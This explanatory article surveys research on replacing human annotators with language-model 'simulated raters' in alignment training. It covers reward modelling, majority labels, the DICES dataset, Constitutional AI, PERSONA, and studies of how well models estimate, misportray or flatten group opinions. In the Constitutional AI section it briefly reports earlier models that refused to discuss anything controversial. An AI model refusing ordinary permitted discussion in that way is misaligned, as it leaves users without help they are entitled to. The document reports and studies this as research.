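# Replacing human raters with simulated ones in AI alignment: the risks to disagreement data

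## Annotator disagreement and where simulated raters enter alignment training

In alignment training, developers adjust a language model so that it behaves as people want. Much of this training depends on people called raters, or annotators, who mark a model's reply as safe or unsafe, or choose the better of two replies. Raters often disagree, sometimes through carelessness and sometimes because their backgrounds and experiences differ. Since 2022, developers have handed a growing share of the judging to language models, which do it for a small fraction of the price. Researchers can also instruct a model to judge as a person of a given age, race or education would. A model whose answers stand in for those of a person or group is called a simulated rater. Researchers dispute whether such answers can or should replace human disagreement.

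### How ratings steer a language model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. First, developers take a base model, trained only to predict text, and train it on questions paired with good answers until it follows instructions. Second, they show raters pairs of replies to the same prompt, record which reply each rater prefers, and train a reward model on these preferences. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single score for any reply. Third, the language model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

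Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons. If two replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap pushes it toward 0 or 1. Training sets the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose seven of ten raters choose A over B. The best fit is a probability of 0.7, which requires a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Because the formula has no term for the rater, the gap is the same whether all ten raters waver between the replies or seven would always choose A and three never would. The final step then makes A more likely for every user, including those who resemble the three who chose B.

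Several recent papers, including *Hidden Consensus* (2026), describe fitting a single reward to pooled judgments as the usual practice and question it. *Hidden Consensus* also lists alternatives that give groups separate weight. Some information is lost even before the reward is fitted. Lambert notes that some early projects let raters mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one reply to another, but kept only which reply they preferred when training the reward model.

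### What a majority label discards

Safety labels lose information in a simpler way, because developers often keep only the majority's answer. Suppose ten raters judge a chatbot's reply to a question about immigration. Seven call it safe, and three, the only raters from immigrant families, call it unsafe. A second reply also splits the panel seven to three, but this time the dissenters don't come from any one group.

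| | First reply | Second reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority label | safe | safe |
| Label distribution | 70% safe, 30% unsafe | 70% safe, 30% unsafe |
| Raters from immigrant families (3) | 0 safe, 3 unsafe | 2 safe, 1 unsafe |
| Other raters (7) | 7 safe, 0 unsafe | 5 safe, 2 unsafe |

The label distribution, meaning the share of raters who gave each answer, shows that both replies are contentious, but not which raters disagree with each other. To learn that, a developer needs disagreement data, which records each person's ratings separately, ideally with facts about the rater. The example also shows how much a majority label depends on who is recruited. If six of the ten raters had come from immigrant families and judged as these three did, the first reply would have been labeled "unsafe".

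*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies posts that three people each labelled for hateful or offensive language. It proposes that this kind of averaging makes models overconfident on the inputs where confidence is least warranted. It extends this claim to reward models and safety tests only as a hypothesis, since its evidence covers one boundary between two labels in one dataset. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes a more theoretical argument from Arrow's theorem, which proves that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. The paper concedes that the theorem's conditions do not carry over directly to reward models. This leaves the weaker point that every way of merging conflicting preferences, including averaging, is a choice that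 favours somebody.

Pluralistic alignment aims to make models serve people whose values differ, whereas ordinary RLHF in effect serves one "representative" user. Some researchers train several reward models instead of one, and others teach a model to ask a particular user what they want. They need data on who prefers what, but Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) point out in *PERSONA* that earlier preference datasets carried no information about the individual or group behind a choice. This lack of data is one reason to simulate raters.

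### Error and real difference

Disagreement is worth keeping only if it carries information, and much of it does not. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace disagreement to the text, the task and the rater. A sentence may be ambiguous, the instructions may be vague, or the rater may be tired, hurried or attached to particular values. They separate systematic variation, which a model could learn because it recurs, from random variation. The random part is large. In one study they cite, raters contradicted their own earlier answers about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

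Systematic disagreement need not follow group lines either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the disagreements in preference datasets into ten categories and found that most came from underspecified prompts or differences in the style of the replies. A rater who likes short answers has a real preference, but probably not one particular to an ethnic group or a generation. Xu and Jurgens similarly report that a rater's background explains little in tasks such as judging word similarity, although political and racial attitudes correlate with judgments of toxic language, including how raters treat African American English.

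Telling rater error from real disagreement in a given case takes more data than most projects collect. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* acknowledges that with three raters per post, a two-to-one split may mean only that somebody misread the post. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.65 between raters' inconsistency and their average harm ratings, meaning that less consistent raters tended to judge content less harmful. A developer who took every split at face value could therefore mistake people with no settled view for a tolerant minority.

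### The DICES dataset

DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) is the dataset that researchers use most directly on this problem. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. A large panel rated the last reply in each conversation. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, but for the part called DICES-350, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of policy, and a "yes" to any question counted as a rating of unsafe.

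The team recruited raters to balance age groups and four racial or ethnic groups, then removed 19 whose work looked careless, for instance because they answered far faster than the others or labeled every conversation the same. That left 104 raters: 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. They rated about 60% of the conversations safe and 33% unsafe, and were unsure about the rest. A companion set, DICES-990, has 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations, from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India.

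Company safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of cases. In 30% of the conversations, the expert label was unsafe and the crowd's majority label was safe; the reverse happened in 4%. The labels therefore depend on whether experts or ordinary raters provide them, and may also depend on which ordinary raters are chosen.

Larger panels give more stable average ratings. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, randomly split the DICES raters into halves and found that the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.95. The average of three random raters correlated with the whole panel's at only 0.72, and the median individual's ratings at 0.51. The whole panel's average is therefore very stable, so disagreement with it is hard to attribute to noise. Subgroup averages are less reliable, because crossing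 five racial categories with two genders leaves roughly ten people in each cell. Aroyo and colleagues also acknowledge that filtering by speed and repetition cannot fully separate sincere disagreement from rater error or poor task design.

DICES has since become a test for simulated raters as well. Movva and colleagues had five language models rate the same 350 conversations, and *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, includes DICES-990. Researchers disagree about how accurate the models are.

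### Constitutional AI: a model labels the preferences

A language model can replace human raters at several points in the pipeline, and the earliest large-scale case was preference labelling. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wanted a model that would decline harmful requests without human labels of harm, partly because crowdworkers in the company's earlier work had rewarded evasive replies. The resulting models often refused to discuss anything controversial.

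The team wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles. First, a model answered a provocative prompt, criticised its own answer under a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it. The team trained a model on the rewritten answers. That model then produced two replies to each harmful prompt, and the team asked a separate feedback model, in a multiple-choice question, which reply was better under a given principle. One principle was to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The feedback model's probabilities for the two options became the training label. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, which the team mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The remaining steps were the same as in ordinary RLHF. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels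 of harm.

AI feedback means ratings that a model produces and developers use in training. In Constitutional AI, these ratings did not simulate any particular people. A label of 0.7 records how strongly one model leaned toward a reply under one principle, though it could be mistaken for the share of a panel that preferred that reply. People's disagreement about harm could enter only through the wording of the 16 principles. The researchers said they chose these principles in an ad hoc way and thought a wider set of stakeholders should redo them. Whether written principles keep a model's own biases out of its labels is a separate dispute.

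### PERSONA: a model supplies the missing groups

PERSONA went further and used a model to supply the disagreement. Castricato and colleagues took records of individuals from US census survey files, added personality traits, values and habits, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 discard profiles that contradicted themselves, which left 1,586 synthetic personas. They took their questions from PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with chatbots, choosing 3,868 prompts that were likely to divide opinion.

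To produce the feedback, GPT-4 answered a prompt without seeing any persona, then saw a profile and rewrote the answer to suit it. The researchers assumed that the persona would prefer the rewritten answer. GPT-4, which had written both answers, then judged the pairs while playing the persona and agreed with this assumption 96% of the time. The dataset has 200 pairs for each persona, or 317,200 in total.

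In a human check, 80 participants each received one of 20 personas and chose answers as they thought that persona would. GPT-4's agreement with them was substantial, mostly 0.6 to 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But because the participants were also imitating the personas, the check shows only that people and GPT-4 read a written profile in much the same way. It doesn't establish that a real person with those characteristics would make the same choices. Castricato and colleagues list this among the risks, and add that role-playing may work less well for underrepresented groups. PERSONA can be useful as a shared test bed for comparing methods without being accurate about anyone, but using it as a substitute for asking people would require evidence that its personas choose as the corresponding real people do.

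### Models as scorers, and how common the practice is

Models also replace people after the labels have been collected. Developers can skip the separate reward model and have a language model grade replies during training, often against a checklist that another model wrote for that prompt. They can also have a model judge the finished system, because human judgments would cost too much or arrive too late. According to Lambert, AI feedback is more common in this kind of evaluation than in training.

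A single experiment can combine these uses. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared what the same budget buys in human and in synthetic preference data. They put a human comparison at about $1.30 and a synthetic one at one to two cents, including the cost of generating the conversation. A model judged each synthetic pair 32 times, and its majority vote became the label. Because all 32 votes came from one model, their 92% average consistency on helpfulness is little evidence of how far 32 people would have agreed. Models trained on the synthetic data did well after $200 to $400 of spending. On helpfulness, human data overtook synthetic data only at $13,000, and for only two of the three base models; on summarization it never did. Another language model produced these scores. Two of the researchers checked the scoring model on 50 comparisons per task, and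 it agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring about typical quality, but it doesn't show how other people would have judged.

By 2026 AI feedback had become ordinary. Lambert calls it a default method and advises newcomers to try it before paying for human data. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long explanatory document, which its model Claude now uses to produce training data, including rankings of responses. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic data has little noise but more bias. But part of what looks like noise in a pooled dataset may be the minority's opinion.

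Much less is publicly known about the narrower practice of telling a model to rate as a member of a particular group. The documented cases are mostly research projects such as PERSONA, and how widely developers use AI feedback does not show how often they simulate groups in commercial training.

Researchers hold four main views on using simulated raters. Defenders argue that a well-prompted model estimates a group's opinion closely enough to be useful, and cheaply enough that developers can consider groups they would otherwise ignore. Others question the accuracy of these estimates, arguing that models portray groups as outsiders describe them and understate how much their members differ. A third view is that people affected by a system are entitled to be asked, however accurately a model predicts their answers. A fourth accepts simulated answers if real ones are used to correct them. For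 example, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, generate a varied pool of simulated respondents and weight them until their combined answers match those of an actual survey.

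## The case for simulated raters as estimators of group opinion

Most proposals to replace people with language models rest on practical advantages. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed sixteen of them, made up of thirteen papers and technical reports and three commercial products. Fourteen mention speed, eight mention cost, eight mention adding demographic diversity to the data, and six mention protecting people from harm. Agnew and colleagues criticise the practice, but they classed ten of the sixteen as in favour of it, five as mixed and one as critical.

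All four motives apply to rating work. One proposal estimated that models were about thirty times cheaper than workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform. Speed matters because developers keep revising what they want from a model. Constitutional AI, one of the sixteen, cites the advantage of not needing new human labels when the objective changes. A simulated panel could include groups that a project can't afford to recruit. It could also spare people unpleasant work, such as provoking a chatbot into harmful answers.

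Speed, low cost and diversity are of little use if the answers are wrong, and Agnew and colleagues note that the proposals often tie their claims about speed and cost to claims about accuracy. Protection from harm depends less on accuracy, since a researcher might accept worse data to spare people distress. The case for simulated raters therefore rests mostly on whether a model can estimate a group's opinion well. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument that it can.

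### Measuring opinion and estimating it

Amin and colleagues start from what a developer wants to know. For a comment x and a group g, they define the target as

f*(x, g) = the average of Y_h(x) over all members h of g

Here Y_h(x) is 1 if person h would call the comment toxic and 0 otherwise, so the target is the share of the group that would call it toxic. Researchers can't observe this share because they can't ask everyone in the group.

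Direct annotation estimates a group's opinion by asking some members for their own judgment and averaging the answers. Perspective-taking asks somebody to estimate the share of the group that holds a view, for instance with the question "What percentage of women would rate this comment as toxic?" A woman can hardly be wrong about whether she finds a comment toxic herself, but when she estimates what other women think, she is guessing, as a man or a language model would be. Amin and colleagues argue that much of the unease about simulated raters comes from comparing people who report their own opinions with models that predict averages. If both predict the average, researchers can check which comes closer.

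The polling study *Forecasting Elections* found that asking voters who they think will win gives more accurate forecasts than asking how they will vote. Voters responded as if each had polled twenty friends. Amin and colleagues make a similar argument about models, whose training text covers many more people than any one person knows.

### The error of a pooled estimate

Suppose that k people, or k samples from a model, each estimate the target. Each estimate has three parts:

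estimate_i = f* + μ + r_i

The bias μ is the average error of such estimates. The remainder r_i varies from one estimate to the next, with mean zero and variance V. Any two remainders have correlation γ, which is positive when the estimators tend to make the same mistakes.

Averaging the k estimates leaves μ as it was, since every estimate contains it. The variance of the averaged remainders is

(1/k²) × [kV + k(k − 1)γV] = γV + (1 − γ)V/k

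In the bracket, kV comes from the remainders taken singly, and k(k − 1)γV from the pairs, each of which contributes a covariance of γV. The mean squared error, or average squared distance from the target, is the squared bias plus this variance:

error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Only the last term shrinks as k grows. The middle term comes from shared error: if estimators draw on the same news and social norms, asking more of them does not remove the mistakes they have in common. Direct labels from randomly chosen group members have zero bias and independent errors, so their error is just V/k. But V is large, because each label can only be 0 or 1.

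In an invented example, suppose 40% of a group would call a comment toxic. A single direct label then has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the average of k labels has a mean squared error of 0.24/k. Suppose also that a model asked for the percentage answers about 60% on average, a bias of 0.2, with a variance of 0.005. One answer from the model then has a mean squared error of 0.2² + 0.005 = 0.045. The table treats repeated samples from the model as independent, which is the assumption most favourable to the model.

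| Answers pooled (k) | Error of direct labels | Error of model samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.080 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.041 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.040 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.040 |

One answer from this model is about as accurate as five labels from group members, even though it is 20 points off. Fifty labels bring the error down to 0.005, which the model cannot reach with any number of samples. The model's advantage also depends on how divided the group is. If only 2% of the group would call a comment toxic, a single direct label has an error of about 0.02, so one person's label is more accurate than an answer from a model with the same bias and variance.

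The five labels and the model have nearly the same squared error, but they make different kinds of errors. If a developer needed only a majority label, five randomly chosen members would get it wrong about a third of the time, while the model, which puts the share near 60%, would get it wrong almost every time. If the model overestimates by a similar amount on every comment, its errors also add up over a dataset, whereas those of small panels mostly cancel.

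Drawing many simulated answers can also make a wrong estimate look precise. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give an example in which the true average is 0.4 and the simulated average is 0.6. With a handful of simulated answers, the margin of error is wide enough to include the true average. With about eighteen, it is too narrow to do so. Huang and colleagues propose testing the model on similar questions that real people have answered, and finding the largest number of simulated answers whose margin of error still covers the human average nearly every time. For yes-or-no questions, they interpret that number as how many people the model is worth. The number varies widely between models and topics, so a developer needs some human answers to find it.

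### What the experiments found

Amin and colleagues tested their argument on 120 online comments that Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) had assembled for *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*. Half the comments targeted women and half targeted men, with equal numbers at low, middle and high levels of predicted toxicity. At least 50 women and 50 men judged each comment for themselves. The share of each group that chose "toxic" or "very toxic" was the value to be estimated, and a separate set of participants gave estimates of it.

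Human outsiders' estimates of a group's opinion varied less than direct labels from the group but were much more biased. When the two cost the same, direct labels were more accurate at every budget Duan and colleagues tried. Outsiders' estimates did better only when direct labels were expensive and money was short, for example when a label cost ten times as much as an estimate and the budget covered only one label. Duan and colleagues explicitly did not recommend replacing direct labels with outsiders' guesses.

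Amin and colleagues then put the same question to language models from the GPT, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families. The prompt defined toxic language, named the group and asked for a single percentage. They also recruited 97 non-binary participants as a third group. In their main comparison, which was between three GPT models and human estimators, a single estimate from a model had a lower error than a single person's estimate for all three groups. The models' estimates had less bias and far less variance. People tended to underestimate the share of the group that would object, while some models overestimated it.

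The models also compared well with people reporting their own opinions. A single model estimate of women's judgments was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct labels from women. Taking more samples from the same model improved accuracy only a little.

Probably the best practical argument for simulated raters is that, for many groups, the realistic alternative to a simulated estimate is no estimate. Most annotation projects collect only three to five labels per item. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) recommended five ratings per comment as the best balance of cost and accuracy, but warned that no merged label would suit every demographic group. Those five raters usually come from the general pool. If a group makes up a tenth of that pool, five randomly chosen raters will include none of its members 59% of the time.

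The result does depend on the model and the prompt. Error varied enough with model family and size that some models beat human estimators and others lost to them, and some mid-sized models did better than larger ones from another family. Combining models from different families brought modest gains, often not enough to match the best single model. Adding definitions to the prompt generally helped the open-weight GPT models, but adding worked examples made GPT-5.1 worse. A developer therefore couldn't know how well a given model and prompt would do without checking them against human answers.

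### When people judge for other groups

Supporters also point out that people are poor at guessing what other groups think. In the experiment by Amin and colleagues, women made clearly larger errors than men when estimating men's judgments. The gap was smaller when both estimated women's judgments. The model tested for comparison, an open-weight GPT model with 120 billion parameters, was about equally accurate for both groups.

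Amin and colleagues explain this by splitting the bias into two parts. One is a distorted picture of who belongs to the group, and the other is a distortion in turning that picture into a number. Call them a and b. The squared bias is then

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

Two errors of −0.1 add up to −0.2, which gives a squared error of 0.04, twice what the two would contribute separately. A man may know few of the women who most mind sexist comments, and he may also judge the women he does think of by his own, more tolerant standard. Both mistakes lower his estimate of how much women mind such comments. The researchers argue that in a model the two distortions come from different stages of training, so they are less likely to push the estimate in the same direction.

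The evidence for this explanation is thinner than the evidence for the result, because nobody can observe the two parts separately. The closest test compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on women's judgments. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, instruction tuning cut the variance of the estimates from about 0.033 to 0.001 but raised the size of the bias from 0.009 to 0.098. So the low variance that lets a single model answer compete with the answers of several people comes largely from instruction tuning, which also increases bias. Amin and colleagues call this soft evidence and suspect that safety training accounts for some of the shift.

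### Why more reasoning can hurt

Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but doing so often made their estimates worse, most visibly for non-binary people. Amin and colleagues read the reasoning and found that the models tended to judge whether a comment met the definition of toxicity instead of estimating how many people in the group would call it toxic.

In one example, the comment contained the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH". A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reasoned that the comment did not target non-binary people and estimated that 42% of them would call it toxic. The real figure was 89%. The raters seem to have reacted to the comment's hostility, whoever it was aimed at.

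Reasoning tended to lower the estimates, so whether it improved accuracy depended on a model's initial estimate. Without reasoning, a smaller Qwen model estimated the average toxicity rate at 79%, against a true rate of 63%, and lowering the estimate made it more accurate. The larger model started at 61%, slightly too low, and reasoning increased its error. Developers can't assume that a setting that improves a model at mathematics or coding will also improve its estimates of group opinion.

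### Rare and narrowly defined groups

Amin and colleagues expected models to do worse on groups that appear less often in training text, and tested this on DICES, the panel ratings of chatbot safety. The error rose for all sixteen models as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latina women. It also tended to be higher for less common racial groups. For example, it tended to be higher for Black raters than for White raters.

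Some of the rise in error for narrower groups may come from the benchmark. DICES has about ten raters for each combination of race and gender, so on an item that splits a group evenly, their average has an error of about 0.025, and even a perfect estimate would appear to be off by that much. The racial difference is harder to explain this way, because the panel has similar numbers of Black and White raters. For several models, though, the error fell as the target narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men, and then to Generation Z men with no more than a high-school education. The error seems to depend more on how well the training text covers a group than on how many labels define it.

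A model can have a low error without distinguishing between groups. Suppose two groups differ by 10 points on a comment, and a model predicts the midpoint for both. It misses each group by 5 points, which adds only 0.0025 (0.05 squared) to the squared error, even though it predicts no difference between them.

To check for this, Amin and colleagues compared the estimated difference between two groups with the real difference, comment by comment. For women and men, the correlation with the real differences was 0.27 for people judging their own group, 0.35 for people judging the other group, and 0.34 for the best model. None of the gaps between people and the best models was statistically significant. For men and non-binary people, human estimates correlated at 0.31 and got the direction right on 68% of comments. Several models did significantly worse, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.08,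 and only GPT-5.1 with low or moderate reasoning matched the human estimates. Women and non-binary people agreed so closely that there was little difference to detect.

The human advantage is real but small in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how the two groups differ. The non-binary benchmark is also less certain, since it averaged about 15 direct raters per comment, compared with about 55 each for women and men. Even so, the models' weakness matters for alignment developers who simulate groups to learn where they disagree, because most of the models estimated those differences worst.

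### Evidence from other tasks

Earlier models also predicted average ratings better than differences between groups. In 2024 Movva and colleagues found that GPT-4's safety ratings correlated with the average DICES rating at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the median human rater. GPT-4 did better than about four-fifths of the individual raters, but worse than the average of any three of them. When the researchers asked it which of two racial groups had found a conversation more unsafe, its answers had almost no relation to the groups' actual ratings, whether they compared White raters with Black, Asian or Latine raters.

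GPT-4's disagreements with the panel also followed a pattern. It passed 27 conversations that most raters called unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given mild advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. It flagged 21 that most raters called safe, usually because the chatbot had voiced a stereotype or failed to object to a hateful remark. More samples would not have corrected these errors, because they reflect a different standard of safety. Reasoning had mixed effects then too. Analysing the conversation first raised GPT-4's correlation on yes-or-no ratings from 0.47 to 0.59, but lowered that of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, from 0.58 to 0.53.

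Newer models have done very well at predicting a whole country's average ratings. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), 555 Americans rated how appropriate acts are in particular settings, such as laughing at a job interview. The predictions of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. Three later models each outperformed at least 96% of the participants. The comparison favours the models, since they were told to predict the average while the participants gave their own views. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is already a report on a shared norm. That is plausible for manners, but less so for whether a joke about one's own religion is offensive. The models' errors also correlated with one another, so pooling several models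 would leave much of the error. One of GPT-4.5's largest errors was on reading in church, which it rated 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 9, while people rated it 6.4.

Other results with recent models are much less favourable. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) tested how well models reproduce the average ratings of different age groups. For the politeness of emails, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was off by about 7.5 percentage points on average. For the offensiveness of Reddit comments, it was off by 14 to more than 19 points, depending on the prompt, and by at least 24 points for people over 50.

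The two studies asked their models for different things, which may explain part of the gap. Amin and colleagues asked for the percentage of a group that would object. Mehrotra and colleagues had the model rate each text on the human raters' five-point scale, and in one version it did so while playing a person from the group. Amin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models described a population's opinions more accurately than they acted them out. The two studies also judged accuracy differently. Mehrotra and colleagues compared averages over a set of texts, where random errors cancel and a consistent bias remains. A model can therefore be as accurate as several raters combined on a single comment and still give a badly wrong figure for how offensive a group finds a body of text.

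### What an accurate average leaves out

For a yes-or-no question, a developer can work out a group's whole label distribution from an accurate average. If 40% of the group would call a comment toxic, 60% would not. This doesn't work on a five-point scale, where an average of 3 could mean that everyone chose 3 or that half chose 1 and half chose 5. Amin and colleagues aim to estimate only the average and treat matching the full distribution of people's answers as a further goal. They also accept that in some decisions the people affected should judge for themselves, even where a model's estimate is more accurate.

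A model that estimates a group's average well can still be a poor substitute for one of its members. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested substitution by replacing each human rater in turn with a model and checking whether the group's level of agreement changed. For film ratings, the model was statistically equivalent to a person, but for fact-checks of political statements, they could not establish equivalence. A model that always returned the group's average would tend to fail such a test by agreeing too closely with the human raters, because the squared distance between a rater and the average is typically half the squared distance between two raters.

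An average also can't show whether the same people object to different replies. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 40% of women would find each of two chatbot replies unsafe. The same women may object to both, which would make them a consistent minority that a developer could serve, or different women may object to each.

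## The case that models misrepresent groups and miss views that were never written down

A model can approximate a group's average opinion and still misrepresent the group's members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that this is likely for any model trained in the usual way on online text. They also object to identity prompts in principle, because these treat a person's race or gender as the source of their opinions. Other critics object that models miss opinions that never reached the training text.

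### Text about a group and text by its members

Online text seldom states who wrote it. A blind woman who posts about immigration probably doesn't mention that she is blind, so a model can't connect her opinion with the phrase "person with impaired vision". That phrase appears mostly in discussions of blind people, often by people who can see. A prompt that contains it therefore tends to draw on text about the group rather than text by its members. Wang and colleagues call the result misportrayal. When they asked GPT-4 for the views of a person with impaired vision on immigration, its answer focused on not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border.

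Outsiders' accounts of a group can also lead to different decisions than the group's own accounts would. Carers and relatives of autistic people have often argued for medical treatment, while autistic people have asked for accommodation and less stigma. A model trained mostly on carers' accounts would mislead a developer about what autistic people want.

The study had 3,200 participants in the United States and covered 16 identities, defined by race, gender, a combination of the two, age or disability. For each identity, the researchers collected 100 answers from members of the group, 100 from outsiders imitating a member, and 100 from each of four models answering as a member. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna, an open model whose makers had removed moralising answers from its training data. Some questions were about life as a member of the group, others about political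 issues, and others about whether a message was toxic.

People and models answered in their own words. The researchers deleted words that named the identity and converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning. They then checked whether each model answer was closer to the nearest answer from a member of the group or to the nearest from someone imitating a member. They also used five other measures, such as the share of words in common, so that the result would not depend on one method.

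Six measures and four models gave each identity 24 comparisons on the question about daily life. The model was significantly closer to the imitators in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, with 48 comparisons, the counts were 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and only 15 for White people. Wang and colleagues suggest that models misportray an identity most when other people mention it more often than its holders do. White people rarely remark on being White, and non-binary people are a frequent subject of public debate.

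These counts measure which human answers the models resembled more, but not how much the resemblance mattered. In many cases the researchers found no significant difference between what members and imitators had written, so a model could resemble the imitators more and lose little accuracy. On the toxicity questions, which are closest to alignment ratings, they found no misportrayal, because identity made little difference to the answers. They accept that simulation may be permissible for labelling datasets that would cost too much to label by hand. However, the toxicity questions covered only three messages, and the researchers compared the answers only by race.

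More recent models can produce a difference between insiders and outsiders that human raters don't show. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) asked 83 Dutch speakers and seven models to rate Straattaal, an urban variety of Dutch with many words from migrants' languages, against Standard Dutch. When prompted to answer as Straattaal speakers, the models rated it above Standard Dutch. Prompting them to answer as non-speakers shifted the gap between the two varieties by 68 points on scales from 0 to 100. Earlier research had found differences in this direction between speakers and non-speakers, but the human participants in this study did not show them.

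Models also misrepresent groups when they judge them instead of speaking for them. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared 193 human annotators with five open models on stereotypes about 50 groups, each defined by several identities at once. The models rated historically marginalized groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and rated White, cisgender, heterosexual men more positively.

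Arif Khan and colleagues measured the gap between model and human ratings by Wasserstein distance, which is how far ratings must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The gap was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline drawn from differences within the human ratings. They also computed a ratio comparing how faithful each model was across subgroups. For every model, the ratio fell below four-fifths, their threshold for fair treatment, on disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status. Because the ratings were about these groups, the study doesn't show how well a model predicts what members of a group, such as Black women, think. But it gives developers a reason to check models that rate remarks about such groups.

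Replacing the identity label with a name can partly remedy misportrayal. "Darnell Pierre" is more likely than "a Black man" to appear in text beside the person's own words. Wang and colleagues found that names usually brought the simulated answers of Black men and women closer to those of real group members, though not for Black men on Llama 2, and that names helped less for White people. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested five open models on 15 groups and found less stereotyped language when prompts used surnames or presented the identity through an interview. But the models sometimes took surnames common among Black Americans for French ones. Names also can't indicate that someone is blind, and blind people were among the groups that models misportrayed most.

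### Why the answers lack variety

All four models in the study by Wang and colleagues gave less varied answers than the groups' own members, on every question and by almost every measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered three of the five positions on the researchers' scale. The models' answers as non-binary people often described the same difficulty, that others ignored their pronouns. The human participants disagreed about pronouns and used different ones.

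Wang and colleagues trace this flattening to the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting the likelier text. That explanation is incomplete. Suppose that people answer some question in the training text, and 70% say yes and 30% say no. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average loss is

loss = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model puts 70% on "yes". A model that put 99% on "yes" would have a loss of 1.39. Training a model to predict text therefore rewards it for reproducing the split, and a perfect predictor would say "no" 30% of the time.

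Some variety may be missing from the pretraining text, if outsiders describe a group in a few familiar ways. But much of the loss probably comes from later training, so flattening looks more repairable than Wang and colleagues suggest. They tested four models, none of them a base model, and suspect that alignment training made the GPT models especially uniform. In the Gemma model that Amin and colleagues tested, instruction tuning removed nearly all the variance between repeated estimates. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) similarly attributes the loss of variation between cultures to post-training and to fine-tuning on surveys.

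Lutz and colleagues found an extreme case in a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters. When the model answered opinion-poll questions as members of American demographic groups, it put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option 88% of the time. It was good at identifying the majority's answer but gave minority answers almost no weight.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often, adds little variety when a model is this certain. A temperature of T raises the odds between two options to the power 1/T. If a model puts 99.9% on one answer and 0.1% on the other, a temperature of 1.4 raises the second only to 0.7%. Higher temperatures also make nonsense more likely. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4's answers became incoherent at 1.4 and were still less varied than people's by three of the four measures.

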